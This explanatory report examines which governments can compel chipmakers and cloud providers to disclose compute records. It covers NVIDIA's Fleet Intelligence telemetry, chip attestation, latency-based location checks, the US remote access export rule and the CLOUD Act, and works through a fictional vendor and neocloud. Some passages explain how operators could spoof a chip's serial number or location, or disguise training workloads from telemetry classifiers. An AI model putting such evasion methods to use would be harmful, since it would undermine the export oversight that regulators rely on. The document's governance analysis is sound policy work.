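# Foreign government access to compute records held by multinational chipmakers and cloud providers

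## What is compelled access, and what decides whether a state can reach a record?

Compelled access is a government's use of legal force or pressure to make a company disclose data. This report covers compute records, which are records of who bought, holds, rents or uses computing hardware, where that hardware is, or how it is running. Vendors (companies that sell chips or servers, or rent out computing power) keep these records to bill customers, honour warranties, find failing parts and satisfy export rules. Since the largest vendors have staff, customers and machines in many countries, several governments may be able to order the same company to hand over the same record.

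A foreign government would want these records because advanced AI is hard to build without leaving traces in them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that frontier developers run their models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which they often rent. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that the US government could use cloud companies' customer records to find out which organisations are doing cutting-edge AI development. A foreign government that obtained the same records could use them to learn how large a rival country's next model will be and which data centre to watch.

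### Five kinds of record

| Kind | Typical entries | What a foreign government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipment records | Buyer, chip model, quantity, serial numbers, delivery address | Who acquired how many chips, and where they first went |
| Customer identity | Legal name, parent company, payment details, login addresses | Who stands behind an account |
| Billing and usage | Hardware rented, hours of use | The scale of a customer's computing |
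| Hardware telemetry (data that chips or their software report automatically) | Chip identity, health, load, power draw, signals of location | Where the chips are now, and what sort of work they are doing |
| Customer content | Prompts, training data, code, model weights | The work itself |

Billing data give away more than one might expect. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that chip-hours convert into a total number of operations. The conversion is a multiplication:

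total operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved

Anyone with a customer's invoice and the chip's data sheet could estimate the most the customer could have computed. A customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, gets 21.6 million chip-hours and could compute at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁵. Both figures exceed 10²⁵, the amount of training computation above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

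But the invoice does not show what the customer did with the chips. The same hours could have gone into training one large model, training a dozen small ones, or running a finished model for its users, so Heim and colleagues treat a customer's total as an upper bound on the size of any single job.

Telemetry can help show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine basic readings taken from Nvidia chips once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without access to the model or its data. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent. A developer who expects to be watched can therefore still hide a good deal, but one who doesn't know that a foreign government is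 reading its telemetry has no reason to try.

Each kind of record is less useful alone than in combination. Customers can falsify much of the identity information they give a cloud company, so a government that obtained only the identity file might be misled. Heim and colleagues judge billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. Telemetry alone would show that a machine was busy, but not who was using it. Serial numbers connect telemetry to a sale, and account numbers connect a bill to a customer, so a government that holds one file has a reason to seek another. But Ansari notes that one cloud company's billing records do not cover chips that a developer owns or rents from another provider.

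Customer content appears in the table mainly for contrast. Compute providers typically cannot retain or inspect a customer's code and data, which Heim and colleagues say is by design. US law also distinguishes content from non-content records about a customer, such as identity, billing and usage. The distinction is imperfect because detailed readings from individual machines could reveal something about the data they process. But a government does not need the content to learn who is training a large model, where, and roughly how large it is.

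### Four routes to a record

A vendor's home state is the country where the vendor, or its ultimate parent company, is based. A host state is any other country where the vendor has hardware, staff, customers or a subsidiary. These labels depend on the company, so Malaysia is a host state for an American chipmaker that sells there and the home state of a Malaysian cloud company that buys the chips.

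The most familiar route is an order to a company that controls the record. The order's reach depends on whether the company can get at the data, and the location of the disk may make no difference. The US Justice Department called this a long-standing principle in the United States and in many other countries when it announced its 2019 white paper on the CLOUD Act, a 2018 statute on access to data that communications and cloud providers hold. Under that principle, a company under a state's jurisdiction must produce data within its custody and control, wherever it stores them.

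The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, contains an international version of the rule. Its Article 18, reproduced by the EU's agency for judicial cooperation (Eurojust, 2024), requires member states to create two powers. The first lets authorities order a person in the state's territory to hand over specified computer data in that person's "possession or control". The second lets them order a service provider that merely offers its services in the territory to hand over subscriber information only, which is roughly the customer's identity and payment details. Under these rules, a vendor that opens an office in a country exposes more kinds of record there than one that only sells to customers over the internet.

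Control also explains why home states tend to reach more records than host states. A parent company can normally instruct its subsidiary to send a file, but not the reverse. An order from the home state can therefore extend to records across the whole group, while a host state's order to the local subsidiary reaches only what that subsidiary can obtain. That may be very little, or everything if the vendor lets all its offices search one worldwide database. A host state can also address its demand to the foreign parent and threaten the local business with fines or the loss of a licence. This pressure works best on a vendor with a lot to lose in that market.

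Corporate arrangements can move control of data from one country to another. Schwartz (2018), in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, describes a "data trust" cloud, in which a non-US company manages the service as trustee for a US-headquartered provider. The trustee uses encryption and trust law to effectively bring the data under its own country's law. Schwartz argues more broadly that the same US legal power produces different results depending on who manages a cloud and how, and that courts had been deciding cases without noticing this.

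A state can also seize a copy on its own territory. This power depends on where the copy is, and the state doesn't need the company's cooperation. Police or security officers with a warrant can enter a data centre and take the machine or copy its contents, even if its owner has no office in the country. Article 19 of the Budapest Convention requires member states to give their authorities a power of this kind over computer systems in their territory. The copy can be a backup, an exported spreadsheet or a file on a sales manager's laptop. Data residency (a choice or promise to store data in a particular country) therefore protects records less than many people assume. A vendor that moves records abroad to get them away from one government puts a copy within another's physical reach, and if the vendor keeps control of the records, the first government can still order it to bring them back.

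The third route goes through an employee. An engineer in one country may have a login that opens a database in another, and a state that can question, threaten or prosecute the engineer may need neither the company's consent nor a server on its soil. Article 19 also covers orders requiring people who know how a computer system works, or how its data are protected, to give the information that a search requires. A state may also make its request more quietly, under a broader duty such as the one in China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens as well as organisations to support state intelligence work. The employer may never find out. A list of the people with working passwords, and of the countries where they live and travel, shows a company's exposure to this route better than its organisation chart does.

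The last route is to ask another government. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, authorities in one country send a request to a designated office in another. If that office accepts the request, its government uses its own legal process to obtain the evidence from whoever holds it, then passes it to the requesting country. According to *The CLOUD Act One Year Later*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, these treaties were still the main way for law enforcement agencies to get foreign counterparts' help with electronic data overseas in 2019.

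A treaty request can obtain only records that the requested state could itself obtain, because that state must still order a company to produce them or seize a copy. The requested state can also refuse or take many months, and it will normally help only with a criminal investigation. An intelligence agency that wants to know a foreign laboratory's computing budget is unlikely to use this channel, because the request would leave a paper record with another government, which might ask what crime was being investigated.

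Governments also steal data, for example by hacking a vendor or planting an agent in its offices. Such espionage is a real danger to compute records, but it does not depend on jurisdiction, and changing the legal arrangements for holding a record does little to prevent it.

### The reachability test

A state can use a record only if it can read it, which for an encrypted record requires the key. Compute providers can routinely encrypt stored records, which protects against disk theft, but if the vendor also holds the key, an order to the vendor still produces readable data. A state can seek the key by the same four routes it uses to reach records. A vendor also cannot assume that the law will spare it from having to decrypt. The agreements that the United States may sign with other governments under the CLOUD Act must be "encryption neutral". According to Morrison Foerster, this means that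 they neither require decryption nor prevent a government from ordering it.

A file can also be unreadable because it lacks the information needed to interpret it. Telemetry labelled only with serial numbers can show that a group of chips ran hot for three months, but identifying whose chips they were requires the sales record that links the serial numbers to a buyer.

All this comes down to a test of two steps, to apply to one record at a time:

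1. List every state that has one of the routes: it can command a company that controls the record, seize a copy on its territory, press an employee who has access, or get another government to do one of these things for it.
2. For each state on the list, ask whether the data it obtained would be readable, taking into account any keys or other records it could reach in the same way.

A state that passes both steps can reach the record. The test does not consider whether the state may do so lawfully or whether another country's law forbids the vendor to comply. It is deliberately pessimistic because a vendor deciding where to keep a file has to plan for what governments are able to do over the file's whole life, and laws and intentions can change faster than the vendor can move a database.

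The test is best applied to each record rather than to the company as a whole, because a government may be able to reach some of a company's records but not others. For example, staff in every office of a chipmaker might be able to search its sales ledger, while only four people at headquarters can open its telemetry.

### An invented vendor

Larkfield is a fictional chipmaker headquartered in California. It sells AI chips to data centres around the world and runs a telemetry service for its customers. A small program on the customers' servers reports each chip's identity, health, load and location signals to a database that Larkfield keeps in Oregon. The service is modelled on Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service. NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

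Larkfield also has an office in Shanghai, where it employs sales staff and support engineers.

One of its customers is Selat, a fictional, Malaysian-owned neocloud in Malaysia. Selat bought several thousand Larkfield chips and has for some time rented 2,000 of them to an AI developer whose parent company is headquartered in Hangzhou, China. Selat knows the developer's name, its parent company and its monthly bill. Larkfield knows what it sold to Selat, and its telemetry shows how heavily the chips are used, but it has no contract with the developer.

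The United States has a particular reason to care about such an arrangement. Its remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on American technology, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

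"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rates at roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. If Larkfield's chips are similarly fast, the 2,000 in Selat's contract are well over it. A data centre already providing such a service when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also adds a licence requirement for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia. The exception for certain US-headquartered buyers and users does not cover Selat.

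To apply the rule to Selat, a US official would need to know who the developer's parent is, how many chips the developer rents, and whether those chips are still in Malaysia. The first two facts are in Selat's files and the third is in Larkfield's telemetry. Beijing might want the same telemetry to learn what Washington can see of a Chinese company's computing. Malaysia has the data centre on its territory. Larkfield's engineers in Shanghai, who help customers across Asia with failing chips, can currently log in to the database in Oregon.

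## Which compute records do chipmakers and cloud providers hold?

Chipmakers have traditionally known who bought their chips but little about what happened to them after the sale, while the cloud companies that bought the chips knew who was renting them. Each company's records were therefore less useful to a government that could obtain only one set. Chipmakers are now starting to learn more about what happens after the sale. NVIDIA is requiring neoclouds outside the United States to run software that reports on their chips, and the remote access rule gives chip sellers a reason to ask who the buyer's customers are.

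### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer downloads the agent, creates a token that enrols the server under the customer's account, and runs a command that connects the agent to NVIDIA's service. The server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

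NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent gathers. The agent collects details of the machine once or when they change. These include each chip's model, serial number and unique identifier, the server's name, its public and private internet addresses, and its software versions. The rest of the data consists of repeated readings, such as power draw, temperature, memory in use, errors, and how busy different parts of the chip are.

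An observer can infer a lot about the work from some of these readings. One measures how much of the time the chip is using its half-precision tensor units, which do much of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Another tracks integer arithmetic, which NVIDIA links to "quantized inference workloads", meaning the running of trained models that developers have compressed to use fewer computing resources. Others count the bytes that pass over the fast links between chips, and heavy traffic suggests that several chips are working on one job.

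Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used nine such readings, taken once a second. NVIDIA lists many more readings but doesn't say how often they are taken, so the same method might do worse on Fleet Intelligence data.

The list does not include prompts, code, model weights or the name of whoever is renting the machine. But the agent reports the server's name, so an operator that names servers after its customers could reveal who is renting them. In NVIDIA's example, the time of the last restart includes the server's time zone, which is a small clue to its location.

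### How a chip proves its identity

A serial number reported by software is only as trustworthy as the software, which runs on a server the operator controls. An operator that had smuggled its chips elsewhere could try to report their serial numbers from a machine in the approved data centre.

NVIDIA's answer to this problem is attestation, a cryptographic check on the chip itself. NVIDIA describes the process as follows:

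1. The agent obtains measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration while the machine is running.
2. The chip signs them digitally, using certificates on the device that trace back to NVIDIA.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares the evidence with reference values from NVIDIA's own firmware builds, and reports a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.

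The result also contains a nonce, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. A nonce is a number meant to be used only once, which stops an operator from recording a good result and replaying it later. Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily or at the customer's request.

A pass is good evidence that the response came from a genuine NVIDIA chip with unaltered firmware, but it does not establish where the chip is or who owns it. The check also works only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but cannot attest it. The identity record for a data centre full of H100s therefore still depends on what software on the operator's own machines reports.

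### How signal delay bounds a location

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A message has to go out and come back, which gives this limit:

greatest possible distance in kilometres ≈ round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

Suppose that Selat's data centre is in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, and that a server in Singapore sends a challenge to one of the chips there. If a valid reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The test rules out China but doesn't establish that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore itself and some Indonesian islands are also within 200 kilometres. Challenges from servers in other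 places would narrow the area.

The reply time sets only a maximum distance. A slow reply might come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network. If the Johor chip took 30 milliseconds to answer, the calculation would allow any distance up to 3,000 kilometres and could no longer rule out Shenzhen. The time the chip needs to sign its reply also increases the maximum distance unless the system subtracts it. An operator can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, provided that the reply really comes from the chip. Location checks need attestation to prove this, because otherwise an accomplice's computer in Johor could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

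It is not entirely clear how much of this Fleet Intelligence does. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* relays a Reuters report that NVIDIA had built software that can indicate which country a chip is in by measuring the delay in communication with NVIDIA's servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, NVIDIA had only demonstrated the feature confidentially at that time and had not formally confirmed it. In November 2026, NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the "identity and location" of their products.

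Yet the list of data the agent collects includes no measurement of delay and no location. The closest item is the public internet address, which gives a rough location, but an operator can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. Customers can also group their servers into "compute zones" by data centre, state or country, but they assign these zones themselves, so the zones are not independent evidence of location.

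In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways of checking a chip's location on accuracy, security, repeatability and how well a regulator could verify the result. They preferred a central system that times replies from chips, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and rated this more robust than other kinds of geolocation, inspections by video or mail, and inventory management tools. If Fleet Intelligence does not time replies, it is closer to an inventory management tool.

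CSET found that location verification would be feasible but "non-trivial", and that timing replies would cost less than inspections in the long run as the number of chips grows. It expected the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warned of significant shortcomings that limit the system's net value and that the policy debate has mostly neglected.

The proposed design would create a new compute record, in which one body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) tracks where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Such a register would be a more attractive target for a foreign government than any one company's telemetry.

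### Does NVIDIA keep the data?

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a managed service. Its agent streams telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud, and the customer views it through an NVIDIA portal. An NVIDIA web page for GPU Health, which appears to be an earlier version of the product, describes the data as "analyzed and hosted for customers to review". The code documentation for the *Fleet Intelligence agent* describes a component that sends data from the server to a "global health endpoint for centralized monitoring and long-term storage". The service retains data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change that period.

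NVIDIA's systems read the telemetry, although the company's original announcement called it "customer managed". Customers decide how long to keep the data and which of their staff can see it, but the service has to read it to compare each server's errors with the server's current state and history and recommend repairs. An order to NVIDIA would therefore produce readable data, as the second step of the reachability test requires.

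NVIDIA can also link the data to a company. Customers join through an NVIDIA account, and NVIDIA's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence* describes a survey and an enrolment application that they see after logging in. NVIDIA can also use the serial numbers to match telemetry to a sale, although the first buyer on record may be a server maker rather than the company now running the chips.

NVIDIA says it will also collect anonymous fault data from all its installations to help it predict which parts will fail. The user guide does not specify whether the customer's chosen retention period applies to this data. A foreign government would learn much less from anonymous fault data than from a named customer's telemetry, unless someone could match the fault patterns to known machines.

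The user guide does not specify the country where NVIDIA stores the telemetry, which NVIDIA employees can open a customer's records, or where those employees work. The United States can presumably reach the data anyway, because NVIDIA is an American company and holds them. Whether any other government can reach them depends on these details.

Copies of the telemetry also exist outside NVIDIA's cloud. The agent first stores its readings in a small database on the server, so police who seized the machine would get recent telemetry. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent can also pass its readings to the operator's monitoring tools. Through the portal, customers can download an inventory of their chips as a spreadsheet and have alerts sent by email or to Slack, the workplace messaging service. A neocloud in Malaysia could have telemetry in its own data centre, in NVIDIA's cloud and in the mailboxes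 of engineers in several countries. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what leaves the server, but they cannot tell from the code who reads the data after they arrive.

### From optional tool to condition of sale

When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that the service was optional and that customers would install it themselves. It also said that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. This denial was clearly aimed at Chinese officials, who had questioned the company about tracking a few months earlier. NVIDIA made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

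The announcement of 30 November 2026 made the service mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. By then the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. NVIDIA presented the requirement as a measure against smuggling and said customers would use the service to verify their chips "for BIS audits". *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the wider compliance programme as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

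The requirement comes from a supplier rather than a statute, but a neocloud that needs NVIDIA's chips may see little difference. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American hardware company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He worried that the new US rules would delay honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region". He also said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get sales approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

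Other parts of the programme will produce more records. NVIDIA will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there. It has also appointed a vice president for global intelligence, whose team will work with the US intelligence and national security community. NVIDIA has not said that this team will see customers' telemetry. A foreign customer might reasonably ask whether it will, because a company can share some kinds of records without being ordered to.

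Congress has considered requiring location checks by law. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to include location verification and exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted. That same month Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who backed the House version, told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in NVIDIA's chips. In September 2026 CSET still described location verification as an option for policymakers. A statute would commit every covered exporter to keeping some record of where its chips are, whereas a chipmaker can withdraw its own requirement or change its terms.

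### The remote access rule

Fleet Intelligence shows what chips are doing. The remote access rule makes it necessary to know whom they are doing it for.

For years, US export law gave cloud companies little reason to ask who their customers were. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

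The rule leaves part of this position in place. Its licence requirement applies to the hardware, and depends on whether the exporter knows that the data centre will serve companies from China or another listed country above the threshold. In US export law, "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking whom the data centre will serve.

The threshold of 12 million is in units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, the data sheet speed is about 989.5 trillion operations per second:

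989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore takes a data centre over the threshold. The same calculation for other common NVIDIA chips gives these results:

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

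Manufacturers commonly put eight of these chips in a server, so 42 servers of B200s, or 336 chips, are enough for the rule to apply. Frontier developers use tens of thousands of chips, so the rule will also cover many customers who are not training frontier models.

An operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are connected so that they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. If Selat gave its Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 near Kuala Lumpur, each site would provide about 7.9 million TPP. If the two sites were linked, the rule would count the total of about 15.8 million.

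It is less clear whether the rule counts customers separately or together. Morrison Foerster describe computing power provided to "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". The difference matters to an operator with two unrelated Chinese customers that each rent 400 H100s. Morrison Foerster advise companies to ask how customers are counted in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will add the two customers' computing power together, and so will need good records even on customers well below the threshold.

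The rule also applies to chips after the first sale. If a data centre buys chips for a permitted use and later rents them to a Chinese company, the rule covers that change of use even if the current holder took no part in the original export.

Exporters have to report some sales that need no licence. The licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It has an exception for buyers and users headquartered in the US, but exporters must report the transactions that fall under it. An exporter can therefore supply an American cloud company's new data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but must still create a record of the sale by reporting it.

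### What an operator now has to know

The rule's tests translate into a list of facts that a company such as Selat must learn about its customers and be able to prove later:

- **Headquarters and ultimate parent.** A contract with a Singaporean subsidiary does not settle the matter if the group at the top has its headquarters in Hangzhou.
- **The real user.** The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a company in a listed country, so an operator needs to know whether its customer is reselling the service.
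- **The model and number of chips available to the customer at one time.** Billing records may not show this. Using 758 H100s for one day costs about as many chip-hours as using 25 of them for a month, but only the first arrangement crosses the threshold.
- **The site, and its links to other sites.**
- **Dates and changes.** If a Chinese group buys a European customer in March, the operator's position may change without anyone touching a server. The date when a service began also matters, because the 90-day grace period is only for services that predate the rule.

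Some sellers already had to collect some of this information. A 15 January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for certain advanced-chip licences to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The company receiving the chips must also have rigorous procedures for checking its customers. The November rule extends the same questions to data centres anywhere in the world.

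The operator will probably pass this information to the chip seller, because whether the seller needs a licence depends on what it knows. Before shipping more chips to Selat, Larkfield will want to know about the developer whose parent company is in Hangzhou. Selat could confirm that it has a covered customer above the threshold without naming it, or it could send a full customer list. If it sends the list, Larkfield will hold both the customer's identity and the chip telemetry, which its engineers in Shanghai can already open. A later section covers ways to answer the question with less data.

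US export regulations generally require companies to keep records of a covered transaction for five years and to let BIS inspect them. Fleet Intelligence keeps telemetry for one year by default, but a copy that a company attaches to a licence application or saves for an audit may become part of the export file, which is kept longer.

| Record | Who holds it | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
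| Sales and shipment records | Chipmaker, server maker, reseller and buyer | Each company's own systems, often in several countries | Generally five years for transactions under US export rules |
| Customer identity and ultimate parent | Cloud provider; also the chipmaker if it asks for the names | The provider's systems, with copies in licence applications to BIS | Five years where the record belongs to a covered export; otherwise company policy and local law |
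| Billing, usage and number of chips available | Cloud provider | The provider's systems | Company policy and local tax and accounting law |
| Fleet Intelligence telemetry | NVIDIA and the operator | NVIDIA's cloud, in a country that the user guide does not name, and the operator's servers | 365 days by default in NVIDIA's cloud, which the customer can change |
| Attestation results | NVIDIA and the operator | NVIDIA's cloud and any reports the operator downloads | The user guide sets no separate period |
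| Proof of location | NVIDIA and the operator; possibly a third party under CSET's proposal | Fleet Intelligence and the files of on-site inspections | No period in the user guide |
| Customer content | The customer, on the provider's machines | The data centre the customer rents | The customer's choice, within the contract |

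## What can the United States demand from a cloud provider?

US prosecutors usually don't need a search warrant to find out who a cloud provider's customers are, what they pay and how much computing they use. It makes little difference whether the provider stores those records in the United States or abroad. The best-known court case about American access to data abroad concerned emails, which have more legal protection than most compute records do.

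### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 Microsoft received a warrant for the emails of a suspect in a drugs investigation. It handed over what it had stored in the United States but refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The warrant was issued under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs law enforcement access to stored electronic communications and did not mention data abroad. As Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire recount in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control" for Privacy Issues* (2020), Microsoft argued that the warrant amounted to a search in Ireland, which Congress had never authorised. The Justice Department answered that the disclosure would take place in the United States, where Microsoft could comply without anyone acting abroad.

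A magistrate judge and a district court sided with the government against Microsoft. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft, though at least five federal courts elsewhere took the government's view in similar cases. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month, and the justices then dismissed the case as moot.

The CLOUD Act added section 2713 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under this section, a provider's duty to preserve and disclose data covers the contents of communications and "any record or other information pertaining to a customer or subscriber" in the provider's possession, custody or control, whether inside or outside the United States. In February 2018, the FBI could not obtain the Gmail data that Google stored abroad for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. It got a new warrant in April, after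 the Act took effect.

Section 2713 defines how far a provider's duty to disclose extends, but it does not entitle the government to any particular record. Prosecutors still need whatever subpoena, court order or warrant the older parts of the law require.

The Act mattered less for compute records than for emails. In its appeal, Microsoft accepted that a court could make a bank produce transaction records from a foreign branch, but it objected to treating a customer's emails the same way and compared them to the contents of a safe deposit box. A cloud provider's invoices and usage logs are much more like the transaction records.

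US courts have ordered companies to produce records held abroad since at least the early 1980s. In one case, a grand jury investigating drug trafficking subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for customers' records in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade the disclosure. A court held it in contempt, and an appeals court upheld the order.

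### Which providers the Act covers

The Act applies to two kinds of provider. An "electronic communication service" lets its users send or receive messages. A "remote computing service" offers the public computer storage or processing over a communications network, which fairly describes a neocloud. A company that runs chips only for its own staff is neither, but prosecutors can still demand its business records with an ordinary subpoena, as they did with the bank.

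The United States can demand records from a foreign provider if a US court has jurisdiction over the company. *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, section 2703 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, mentions foreign providers among those that may receive a demand. According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a web page by Amazon's cloud business, the Act covers any provider that operates or has a legal presence in the United States, such as a European cloud company with American operations. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* describes a looser test of "minimum contacts" with the United States, the usual constitutional standard for a court's power over an outsider.

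Suppose Selat, the invented Malaysian neocloud, has no American office, staff or customers, and its main link with the United States is its contract to buy Larkfield's chips. Selat is outside the Act as AWS describes it, but under Microsoft's description prosecutors could at least argue that the Act applies, though buying from an American supplier seems a weak basis for that argument. If Selat opened a branch in Texas, it would be much harder to argue that the Act did not apply.

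### The ladder of legal process

Section 2703 provides for three main kinds of legal process. The more a demand obtains, the more the government has to show.

| Legal process | What the government must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Reasonable relevance to an investigation; no judge has to approve it in advance | Name, address, payment details, network addresses, session times, length of service and types of service used |
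| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | All other non-content records about the customer, such as itemised usage, the number of chips rented and telemetry tied to the account |
| Warrant | Probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime | Content, such as prompts, training data, code and model weights |

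A subpoena is an order to produce evidence. It can come from a grand jury, the group of citizens who decide whether to charge someone with a federal crime, or from an agency that has the power to issue its own. With a subpoena, the government can get most of a customer's identity file from a cloud provider, including a record of the bank account or credit card used to pay the bills.

The list does not include the customer's ultimate parent company, which matters a great deal under the remote access rule. A cautious provider might therefore insist on a court order before handing over its records of who owns the customer. This would probably delay investigators rather than stop them, since they could begin with a name and a bank account in Hangzhou.

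Billing and usage records are harder to classify. A subpoena covers the "means and source of payment", the types of service used, and "records of session times and durations". A prosecutor could argue that renting 2,000 chips for 90 days is a session with a duration. The provider could reply that a session means a login, and that the government needs a court order to obtain the number of chips. If the prosecutor won, the government could use subpoenaed records alone to estimate the customer's total computation by the chip-hour method.

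Providers might not insist on the stricter reading. Amazon's *Information Request Report* (2016) classed billing information and "certain purchase history and service usage information" as non-content, which Amazon would produce if subpoenaed. Microsoft also requires a subpoena or its local equivalent for non-content data.

Whether the government needs a warrant depends on whether the record is content, not on how revealing it is. A log showing that a customer ran 10,000 chips at full load for three months is not content, because the provider wrote it about the customer, who did not store or send it. The same is true of most of what Selat knows about its Chinese client.

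A customer might seek more protection under *Carpenter v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Before that decision, people generally had no constitutional claim to privacy in records that a third party held about them. A customer could argue that second-by-second telemetry reveals as much about a laboratory as phone location data reveal about a person. But the Court was concerned with tracking people's movements, and a company's computing bill looks closer to bank records, which the Court held in the 1970s to be the bank's own business records.

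Some compute records, such as an inventory of a data centre's chips by serial number, are not about customers. The restrictions in section 2703 protect only customers' records and communications, so an ordinary subpoena should be enough to obtain such an inventory.

A document's protection can also depend on who is asked for it. If Selat keeps its customer list in Microsoft 365, prosecutors would need a warrant to get the list from Microsoft, for which it counts as content because it is a customer's stored file. If they had jurisdiction over Selat, they could get the names from Selat with a subpoena.

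Deleting records on schedule offers only partial protection. Under the U.S. Code, a provider must preserve existing records for 90 days if the government requests it, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. Neither request needs a judge's approval. A neocloud that normally deletes detailed telemetry after a month could have to keep what it has for six months while prosecutors seek an order.

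A more important limit is that there must be an ongoing criminal investigation. The government cannot get an order under section 2703(d) just because it is curious about a foreign laboratory's computing budget. But wilful violations of US export rules are crimes, so it could get one if it suspected that someone had deliberately broken the remote access rule. Intelligence agencies have separate powers, which the next section covers.

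### What counts as control

The CLOUD Act does not define "possession, custody, or control." Hemmings and colleagues expect judges to look to the federal rules on evidence in lawsuits, which use the same phrase and which courts have applied in many decisions. Some courts applying those rules ask whether a company has a legal right to the record, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to get it. Hemmings and colleagues think a high degree of either would probably be enough, and that courts may also find control where a company has a moderate degree of both.

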